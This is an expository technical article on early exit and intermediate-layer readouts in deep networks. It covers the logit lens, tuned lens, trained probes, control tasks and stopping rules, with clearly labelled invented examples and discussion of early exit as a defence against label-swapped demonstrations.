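# Shallow-layer sufficiency in deep networks and early exit, for speed and against misleading context

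## Layers, predictions and stopping early

A deep neural network turns an input into a prediction through a sequence of layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output and passes the result to the next. Users normally see only the last layer's output. *Shallow-layer sufficiency* is the finding that an intermediate layer often already supports the correct prediction, given a stated method of reading that layer. *Early exit* builds on this finding by stopping the computation at an intermediate layer and using the prediction available there.

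Engineers developed early exit to save time and energy. Researchers have since proposed using it in language models to protect against false examples and other misleading text in a prompt. To save time, early exit only has to give nearly the same answers as the full network with less computation. Showing that it does this doesn't establish that it protects against misleading text, which requires better answers than the full network gives, at least on inputs where the full network goes wrong.

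### From input to prediction

*Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes a generic deep network as a chain of $L$ functions. The first takes the input, each later one takes the previous function's output, $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$, and the last output, $h_L$, gives the prediction. Running the whole chain is a *forward pass*. A designer can get a prediction midway by attaching a small classifier $c_i$ to layer $i$, which produces an *intermediate prediction* $y_i = c_i(h_i)$.

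Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the largest version of GPT-3, each token's vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers.

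A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name *residual stream* for the running total at each token. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers: attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feedforward block. If $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, then

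$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $m_l$ that of the MLP. Subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it thus gives exactly what the layer contributed, which is how Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compare early layers with late ones.

The attention sublayer has several *attention heads* that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query vector, and for that token and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and each key determines a weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's stream by a matrix,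 applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention is therefore the only way an earlier part of the prompt can influence the answer at the end.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream at the final token and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix. This produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. If we consider only two answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its score minus the score of the second. A difference of zero gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of about 1.4 gives 0.80.

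The unembedding is linear, so the scores are also a sum once the scale factor in the final normalization is fixed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum as contributions from every attention head, every MLP and the original token vector. A late layer can therefore increase an answer's lead from earlier layers, or reduce it until another answer scores higher.

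### Prompts with and without examples

A user can teach a language model a task without retraining it by placing worked examples in the prompt. Each example, or *demonstration*, pairs an input with its label, such as a film review followed by the word "positive". The prompt ends with an unlabeled input, and the model's next-token probabilities at that point are its answer. Brown and colleagues called prompts with typically 10 to 100 demonstrations *few-shot*, and prompts with only an instruction *zero-shot*. Here, a *zero-shot prediction* is the model's answer to the question alone, without demonstrations or any other supplied context, such as a document.

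Demonstrations usually help. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. In most of the tasks Brown and colleagues studied, the benefit grew with the size of the model. A system that discarded all demonstrations would lose this gain, so any defence against false demonstrations has to be judged partly by how much of the gain it keeps.

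### Early exit and overthinking

An early-exit system needs a way to read a prediction from each layer and an *exit rule*, a test that determines where to stop. The usual rule compares the system's confidence with a threshold. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule for classification. At each layer $l$, the system computes the probability of each possible label and takes the largest as its confidence, $C_l$. It stops at the first layer where $C_l$ is at least the *exit threshold* $\lambda$ and returns that layer's most probable label. If no layer meets the threshold, the system uses the last layer's prediction.

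*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019), a study of image classifiers, defines *overthinking* in terms of a network's internal layers, whereas earlier work had used the term for a property of the network as a whole. Under this definition, a network overthinks an input when it reaches a correct prediction before its final layer. The overthinking is *wasteful* if the prediction stays correct, since the remaining layers use computation without changing the label, and *destructive* if the prediction is wrong by the final layer.

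Both forms appeared in VGG-16, a standard image network, on a task with 200 classes. Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers along the network's depth. The first, at about 15% of the full computation, already gave the correct label for 24% of the test images. The complete network was right on 59% of the images, while at least one of the seven predictions, internal or final, was right on 75%. So on 16% of the images, at least one internal classifier was right but the final prediction was wrong, which is the destructive form.

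Since about 2025, both terms have also been used in work on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. There, "early exit" means cutting the chain short, and "overthinking" means continuing to write after the solution has settled. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, shortened such chains by an average of 19.1% to 80.1%. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. These methods reduce the number of tokens, but each token still goes through every layer. From here on, both terms refer to layers.

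### Three separate questions

An early exit is useful only if the answer is present at an intermediate layer, the system can tell that it is, and stopping there is better than continuing. Many experiments address only the first condition.

To test whether a layer contains the answer, an experimenter decodes the layer and compares the output with the known label. The outcome depends on the decoder, which may be the model's own unembedding (the logit lens), the unembedding with a learned correction (the tuned lens), or a trained classifier. In a task with two labels, a layer with no relevant information will still match the correct one by chance about half the time, so accuracy over many inputs is a better measure than a match on a single input.

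An *oracle exit* relies on information that is unavailable when the model is in use. Kaya and colleagues calculated that stopping VGG-16 at its first correct prediction would cut the average computation by 43%, but they called the assumption impractical, because knowing which prediction is correct requires the true label. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) uses a different oracle for language models, which exits at the shallowest layer whose prediction matches that of the final layer. This gives an upper bound on the possible savings in computation. It counts any exit that disagrees with the final layer as a failure, even when the final layer is wrong, so it cannot be used to find cases where exiting early would correct an error.

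In use, the system has to decide when to exit from a signal such as confidence, which can be low on the inputs where an early exit would prevent an error. On images that VGG-16 first classified correctly and then got wrong, the correct internal predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3, against about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Many of these images therefore passed the exits and received the wrong final answer. An exit rule based on confidence prevents some of the errors that an oracle would, but probably far from all of them.

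Whether stopping early is better depends on the standard of comparison. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) judges exits by how many layers a model can skip while its accuracy stays close to that of the full model, and finds less room for this in newer generations. Wynn and colleagues want to protect against misleading context, so they compare the early-exit answer with the zero-shot prediction. Their measure is the error with context minus the error without it, which is positive when the context did harm and negative when it helped. They average it over a mixture of good and bad contexts, because in deployment the kind of context is unknown. Stopping early on every prompt might prevent some errors caused by false demonstrations but leave others that the later layers would have corrected.

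### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A language model with four layers has to label a film review as positive or negative. The review is positive, but the prompt contains demonstrations with the two labels swapped. Decoding the model after each layer gives these probabilities:

| After layer | Correct label | Wrong label | Leading label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
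| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none (tie) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | correct | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | correct | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.70 |

This is destructive overthinking. The correct label's score leads by about 1.4 after layer 3 and trails by about 0.8 after layer 4, so the last layer has shifted the difference by 2.2 towards the swapped label. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a comparable rise and fall in the average accuracy of real models given false demonstrations.

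With an exit threshold of 0.65, the system stops after layer 2, having run half of its layers, and returns the correct label. With a threshold of 0.75, it stops after layer 3, having run three quarters of its layers, and again returns the correct label. With a threshold of 0.90, no layer qualifies, so the system runs to the end and returns the wrong label.

Raising the threshold keeps the early-exit system closer to the full model, which is normally the cautious choice. In this toy example the full model is wrong, so raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 turns a right answer into a wrong one. The same thing happens outside the toy example. Wynn and colleagues report that for many of their models and datasets, the risk does not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases, which rules out several standard methods for choosing the threshold.

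The result at 0.90 also depends on what the system does when no layer passes the test. Kaya and colleagues have it return the most confident prediction from any layer, which in this example is the correct one from layer 3. Wynn and colleagues propose falling back on the zero-shot prediction, which removes all influence of the swapped labels but requires another forward pass. The answer is then as accurate as the model is without examples.

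Confidence alone does not separate the right answers from the wrong one in the table. Layers 2 and 4 both have a confidence of 0.70, but only layer 2 is correct. The thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 work because the correct predictions happen to come first.

Suppose layer 1 gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, and the other layers stay as they were. Its confidence in the wrong label is then 0.95, so the model stops there with the wrong answer under all three thresholds. Any threshold high enough to reject this prediction would also reject layer 3's correct one, which has a confidence of only 0.80. With these demonstrations, the full model would have been wrong anyway. But if the demonstrations had been correct and layer 4 had given the correct label a probability of 0.90, the full model would have been right, and exiting early would have produced an error.

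Real models behave like this. Wynn and colleagues found that early layers are often overconfident in wrong answers, and that text decoded from very early layers is extremely poor. They therefore allow exits only from the halfway point onward, which is layer 16 in a 32-layer model. They chose that point by experiment on their own tasks and expect that other applications may need a different one. In the invented model, the equivalent limit is layer 2, and with it the three thresholds behave as they did at first.

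## How a prediction is read from an intermediate layer

Text decoded from an early layer can be poor either because the layer does not yet contain the answer or because the decoder fails to extract it. The three usual decoders are a trained probe, the logit lens and the tuned lens. Each converts the residual stream $h_l$ at the last token of the prompt, after layer $l$, into scores for possible answers, without changing the model.

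### Trained probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind is linear and computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_l + b),$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row for each label. An MLP probe adds a nonlinear layer in between. Either kind needs inputs with known labels, and the experimenter trains a separate probe for each task and each layer. With two labels and a stream of 4,096 entries, $A$ contains only 8,192 numbers, so training is cheap. A probe over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 205 million numbers per layer. The internal classifiers that Kaya and colleagues attached to an image network work in much the same way.

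Probes can fail when the prompt changes. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a model's vectors under one prompt. The probes reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). After methods such as prompt tuning altered the prompt, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding the prompt to a similar length also lowered their scores. When a prompt contains false demonstrations, a probe trained on clean prompts might therefore miss an answer that is still present in the vectors.

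### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the intermediate stream:

$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

One forward pass produces the residual stream at every layer, so the only extra computation is a matrix multiplication per layer. At the last layer, the logit lens gives exactly the model's output.

The method works to the extent that later layers make only modest changes. The model's real scores are

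$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k>l}(a_k + m_k)\Big),$$

where the sum contains everything that the later attention and MLP sublayers add. The logit lens sets this sum to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The later layers may add a similar vector on every input, and the output step may depend on it.

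In GPT-2, the predictions from successive layers move fairly steadily towards the final answer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, Belrose and colleagues found that the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

They also found that the lens was biased towards some tokens. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the final layer's average using *KL divergence*, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. This is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size.

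### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these faults. It transforms the stream before decoding it:

$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. The square matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's representation into the form that the output step uses. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the final layer's. It uses ordinary unlabeled text, because the target is the model's own output.

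In their setup, training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a machine with eight A40 processors could train the lenses for all layers in under an hour. For a stream of 4,096 entries, $A_l$ has about 16.8 million numbers, less than a tenth as many as the vocabulary-wide probe above would need.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models, and its bias was much lower. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed one direction at a time from the stream and measured the effect on both the lens's prediction and the model's output. Directions with a larger effect on the prediction also tended to have a larger effect on the output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

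Training the tuned lens to imitate the last layer has its own drawback. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. On a prompt with false demonstrations, the lens could in principle show the last layer's error at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues nevertheless used the tuned lens to reproduce Halawi and colleagues' overthinking result in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models that the logit lens reads badly.

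The lens's accuracy also depends on the text it was trained on. In *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a tuned lens only on ARC, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, its best accuracy at any layer was 52.63%, while the untrained logit lens reached 83.94%. Belrose and colleagues trained on general text and got better results. Their lens for LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

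### Four meanings of "sufficient"

The statement that a layer is sufficient can mean any of the following:

1. Some trained classifier can recover the correct label from the layer.
2. The model's own output step, applied to the layer, scores the correct label above the other labels.
3. The layer's top answer is the same as the final layer's.
4. The layer's top answer is correct.

The last two require choosing a readout, since the top answer may depend on it. In this invented example, a system reads layer 16 with the tuned lens and takes the result as the layer's answer. The example contains four film reviews, all positive.

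| Review | Trained probe | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Final layer | Meanings that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative | negative | positive | 1 |
| B | positive | negative | positive | positive | 1, 3, 4 |
| C | positive | positive | positive | negative | 1, 2, 4 |
| D | negative | negative | negative | negative | 3 |

B and D count as successes if an experiment measures agreement with the final layer, but B and C do if it measures correct answers. An agreement score therefore counts C as a failure, even though C is the kind of case that matters for protection against misleading text.

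The prediction also depends on which tokens are allowed as answers. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), a model had to classify news as A or B, but in the middle layers its top token over the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word. Comparing only A with B always produces an answer, even at a layer that barely favors either.

Halawi and colleagues compare only the labels' probabilities, and then calibrate. In a task with two labels, they count a prediction as correct if the correct label's probability is higher than that label's median over the dataset. For example, if a layer gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.6 on every review, its uncalibrated predictions would all be positive, but calibration makes them positive only for the half of the reviews with the higher probabilities. This removes a constant bias toward one label, but it requires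 a balanced set of inputs from the same task, which a system answering a single prompt may not have. Their accuracies measure how well a layer separates the classes, and may be higher than the accuracy of its uncalibrated answers.

### When the probe does the work

A vector that preserves the whole input also preserves, in principle, the information needed to answer any question about it. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could then compute the answer itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the model had done. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to detect this.

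Their main example was part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags from language, so a probe can score well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

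A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, because it can memorize most of the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on real ones, which was 97.2%.

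Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize. Differences in probe accuracy across layers may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorize from each layer.

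*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unnatural problems that reward pure memorization, because they give a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, even though it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason for caution about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the information from the layer.

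Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes recognized only where in a chain of reasoning a vector came from. It shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls.

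Halawi and colleagues answer the objection by using the logit lens, because they regard high probe accuracy as often "a low bar to clear". With two labels, the lens's preference is

$$d = (w_+ - w_-)\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(h_l),$$

where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the unembedding rows for "positive" and "negative". This is a linear probe on the normalized stream, but its weights come from the model's pretraining and can't adapt to the task. (Calibration adjusts only the cutoff.) If it separates the classes well, the layer already represents the answer along a direction that the output step reads. A trained probe should then succeed too, while a successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful logit lens.

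An answer that can be read from an intermediate layer may not affect the model's later computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats logit-lens results as evidence about what the layer's vectors represent, and separately alters those vectors to test whether the model uses them.

A trained probe may compute part of the answer itself. An engineer who only wants correct answers sooner can accept this, provided the probe remains accurate on new prompts. That possibility is a more serious problem for Halawi and colleagues' conjecture that a model "knows" the right answer and then imitates a wrong one, because the knowledge could be in the probe rather than the model.

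### When the lens misses the answer

The logit lens can also miss information that a layer contains. Suppose a layer encodes "positive" versus "negative" along one direction, while the output step reads a direction at right angles to it. The logit lens would then favor neither label, even if the layer separated the reviews perfectly. A suitable $A_l$ could rotate the first direction onto the second and make the answer visible.

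Decoding an intermediate layer directly can miss information that a learned probe recovers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding the middle layers directly gave an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, while a learned linear lens reached 0.30 to 0.36. The learned lens also made the start of one computation visible six layers earlier. Ma and colleagues report that on ARC, a linear probe recovers information about the answer much earlier than the logit lens does.

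The effect of the tuned lens varies widely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that on a geography task, it raised the score at layer 27 of a Qwen model from 0.002 to 0.576. It made little difference in Pythia, and in Gemma-2-2B it helped at layer 22 but did not fix the final layer. In a small exploratory test, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant change in its BoolQ results when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned one. On image tokens, *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language and vision models, but did worse than the logit lens for the other three.

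A low logit-lens score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer. If the tuned lens also fails, the evidence is stronger, but the layer may still encode the answer in a form that no affine map can extract. The first layer at which the answer can be decoded with a lens is best treated as an upper bound on where the answer forms.

### Checking the tuned lens for bias towards frequent words

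At early layers, the tuned lens mostly returns very common tokens such as "the". In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the model starts with a guess based on word frequency. But frequent tokens have a large influence on the KL loss, so the lens might have learned to decode them better than others.

The first check compared each token's probability, averaged over many text prefixes, at intermediate layers and at the final layer. The tuned lens's averages at intermediate layers matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. This shows that the tuned lens does not inflate frequent tokens overall. The test is fairly weak, though, because a lens that always returned the average final distribution, whatever the layer contained, would also pass.

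In a second, more direct check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that the lens received updates for "the" about as often as for a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. If training frequency had caused the result, "the" should have become about as rare among the top predictions as those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, however, it remained the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is good evidence against the bias explanation, though the test altered only one token.

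They also compared the lens with an experiment that does not use one. They copied the stream from a sentiment prompt into the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt and recorded the answer. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the change came near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B the two layers did not match, partly because the lens ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top answers. The tuned lens seems reliable enough to compare broad stages of processing in these models, but the exact layer where it finds an answer needs independent confirmation.

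### Newer readouts

Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* replaces all the later layers with one matrix, $J_l$, and computes $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)$. The matrix describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ affects the final stream at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It is computed from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to its outputs. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

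*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, and that the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. A forum post, *J Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models.

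The Jacobian lens has a more basic drawback for early exit, which requires a prediction of the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns that the lens instead shows what the model could be led to say at some point.

Ma and colleagues propose SimLens, a readout for early exit that needs no training and applies to tasks with single-token answers. At layer $l$, it keeps only the vectors of the prompt's start token and a candidate answer token. It runs these two vectors through the remaining layers, applies the unembedding and scores the candidate. The best-scoring candidate is the prediction.

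On ARC, SimLens rose above the baseline at layer 14 and matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the logit lens began to rise only at layer 21. Without the start token, SimLens needed more than 20 layers to match the full model. Ma and colleagues say this is because the start token carries information about the whole context.

The headline comparison for SimLens probably overstates its benefit. Across six combinations of model and dataset, SimLens averaged 0.68 accuracy at its best layer, against 0.25 for direct decoding at the same layer. But on BoolQ with LLaMA-7B, direct decoding scored 0.000, far below what guessing between two answers would give. Most likely its top token was usually not an answer, while SimLens chose only among valid candidates. With each method at its own best layer on BoolQ, SimLens scored 84.86% and the logit lens 83.94%. The main advantage of SimLens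 is that it finds the answer at an earlier layer.

Success at layer 18 shows that the later layers no longer need most of the prompt, but not that the answer is complete there, because those layers still process the two remaining tokens. None of the four meanings quite covers this case. Keeping only two tokens also saves computation, since the amount needed in the remaining layers no longer grows with the length of the prompt. Ma and colleagues use this in an early-exit system, SimExit, which checks its confidence with a linear approximation of SimLens that takes less computation, and switches to two tokens once the confidence is high enough. On average, SimExit ran 1.15 times as fast as the full model at its most accurate settings, and 1.40 times as fast when they allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point.

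## Internal classifiers and rules for when to stop

The logit lens applies the model's existing output step to every layer. The older approach to early exit, developed on image networks, is to build a separate classifier for each exit. Such an *internal classifier* resembles a trained probe, except that the system may return the classifier's answer to the user. The designer has to decide where to put the exits, how to train the classifiers and which exit rule to use.

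### Placing the exits

Every input that reaches an exit must pass through its classifier, and that computation is wasted if the input doesn't leave there, as *ERDE* (2025) points out. Suppose a classifier uses 1% of the computation of a full forward pass, and 60% of the pass remains after the exit. If inputs would otherwise run to the end, the exit saves computation only when more than 1/60 of the inputs that reach it, or about 1.7%, leave there. With several exits the calculation is harder, because some of those inputs would have left at a later exit anyway. Scardapane and colleagues note that the number of possible placements grows exponentially with depth, so an exhaustive search is feasible only for small networks.

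Most designers use a simple rule instead. Kaya and colleagues attached their six classifiers at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full computation. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), an earlier and influential design from 2016, placed the first exit according to the difficulty of the data. This exit could go directly after the first layer for handwritten digits but had to come later for harder images. Any further exits were spaced evenly.

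The early layers of an image network produce large outputs, so a classifier that read them directly would need many weights. Kaya and colleagues shrank each output by pooling, which merges neighboring values, then applied a single fully connected layer. With pooling, the network was at most about three times its original size, rather than up to 18 times larger, and the computation per image hardly changed. They kept the classifiers simple for the same reason researchers prefer simple probes.

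### Training the exits

The designer can train the internal classifiers on a frozen network or train everything together. Freezing leaves the original weights and final predictions unchanged, and it shortens training. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, training with the network frozen took 25 passes through the training data instead of 100, and each pass took about a third as long as in the original training.

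In joint training, the exits and the network learn at the same time from a weighted sum of losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + \sum_i \tau_i \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the errors of exit $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its weight. Kaya and colleagues start every weight at 0.01 and raise it steadily to the exit's share of the full computation, so the first exit ends with a weight of about 0.15 and the last with about 0.9. Their reasoning is that early exits have less capacity to learn. Teerapittayanon and colleagues found an advantage in the opposite choice. In a version of the image network AlexNet with one early exit, a weight of 1.0 on that exit and 0.3 on the final one gave about 1% higher accuracy than equal weights.

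Internal classifiers are more accurate when trained jointly with the network than when trained on a frozen one. On Tiny ImageNet, an image classification task with 200 classes, the original VGG-16 reached 58.6% accuracy. Its best internal classifier reached 59.3% on the frozen network and 63.1% after joint training. For ResNet-56, a deeper network with an original accuracy of 53.9%, the best internal classifier reached 50.1% on the frozen network and 54.1% after joint training.

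The two methods also support different conclusions. When the network is frozen, a correct early prediction followed by a wrong final one is evidence about the original network. Joint training pushes the early layers to support the right label, so it creates some of the sufficiency found there. Results from jointly trained networks are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary language model, which is trained without exits.

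According to *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024), the most common method is to train the network and its exits jointly, but the paper recommends training the network alone first and then continuing jointly. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) also describes alternating between updating the network and updating the exits. In all three methods, late exits learn from easy inputs that would normally have left at an earlier exit. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) avoids this by training a late exit on an input only if no earlier exit gave a correct answer with enough confidence.

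### Confidence and entropy

Kaya and colleagues use the highest-probability rule introduced earlier, with one threshold for the whole network. BranchyNet uses entropy instead, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The system stops at exit $n$ if the entropy is below that exit's threshold, $T_n$. Scardapane and colleagues say the method's drawback is having to choose a separate threshold for each exit.

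With two labels, the two rules are equivalent once the thresholds are adjusted, because entropy falls whenever the higher probability rises. With three or more, they can disagree. In the following invented example, a network with six exits, including the final one, classifies a news article about sport. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Exit | Sport | Business | Politics | Highest probability | Entropy |
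|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 6 (final) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

With a probability threshold of 0.8, the system stops at exit 1 and wrongly returns "business". If the designer removes exit 1, the system runs to the end and is wrong again. An entropy threshold of 0.8 also stops it at exit 1. Without exit 1, the entropy rule stops at exit 2 with the right answer, but "sport" leads there by only 0.02. Entropy is lower at exit 2 than at exit 3 because the network gives politics very little probability at exit 2, although it splits the rest almost evenly between the other two labels. A rule based on the gap between the top two labels would rate exit 3 as more confident than exit 2,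 because the gap at exit 3 is 0.40.

All of these rules use the output of one exit at a time, so none can distinguish the confident mistake at exit 1 from a confident correct answer.

The savings from BranchyNet depended on the task. On handwritten digits, 94.3% of the images left LeNet, a small network, at its first exit. The network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor and was just as accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 55.3% of the images left a 110-layer ResNet at one of its two early exits. The network ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.70% to 79.17%.

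Teerapittayanon and colleagues measured these times on one image at a time. When a processor handles several inputs as a batch, all of them have to finish before the next batch can start, which reduces the benefit of exiting early. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls the need for small batches a main drawback of early exit.

### Agreement between exits

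In 2020, several groups applied early exit to BERT, a Google language model then standard for classifying text. *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) used BranchyNet's entropy rule and cut running time by up to about 40% with little loss of quality.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, proposed PABEE, a stopping rule that does not use confidence. It keeps a counter that starts at zero, rises by one when an exit predicts the same label as the previous exit, and returns to zero when the labels differ. The system stops when the counter reaches a chosen number, called the *patience*.

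In the example above, a patience of 2 gives the right answer. The confident mistake at exit 1 has no effect, because exit 2 disagrees with it. Exits 2, 3 and 4 agree on "sport", so the system stops at exit 4. A patience of 3 is too high because the label changes at exit 5, before the counter reaches 3, and the system runs to the end and returns "business". The rule also fails when several exits in a row make the same mistake. If exits 2 and 3 had also favored "business", a patience of 2 would have stopped the system at exit 3 with the wrong answer.

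Zhou and colleagues tested the rule mainly on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, using 12 layers and a patience of 6. This setting prevents the system from stopping before layer 7, which limits the speed-up to 12/7, or about 1.7 times. The measured average was 1.57 times. The average score over eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the full model scored 84.6% and PABEE 85.1%, while the entropy rule scored 81.7% and the highest-probability rule 81.5%. Those two rules were set to run faster, at 1.88 and 1.95 times the original speed, but Zhou and colleagues' curves also show PABEE scoring higher at equal speeds.

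With BERT itself, however, accuracy on the same task fell from 84.5% to 83.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened because BERT's pretraining never connected its middle layers to an output.

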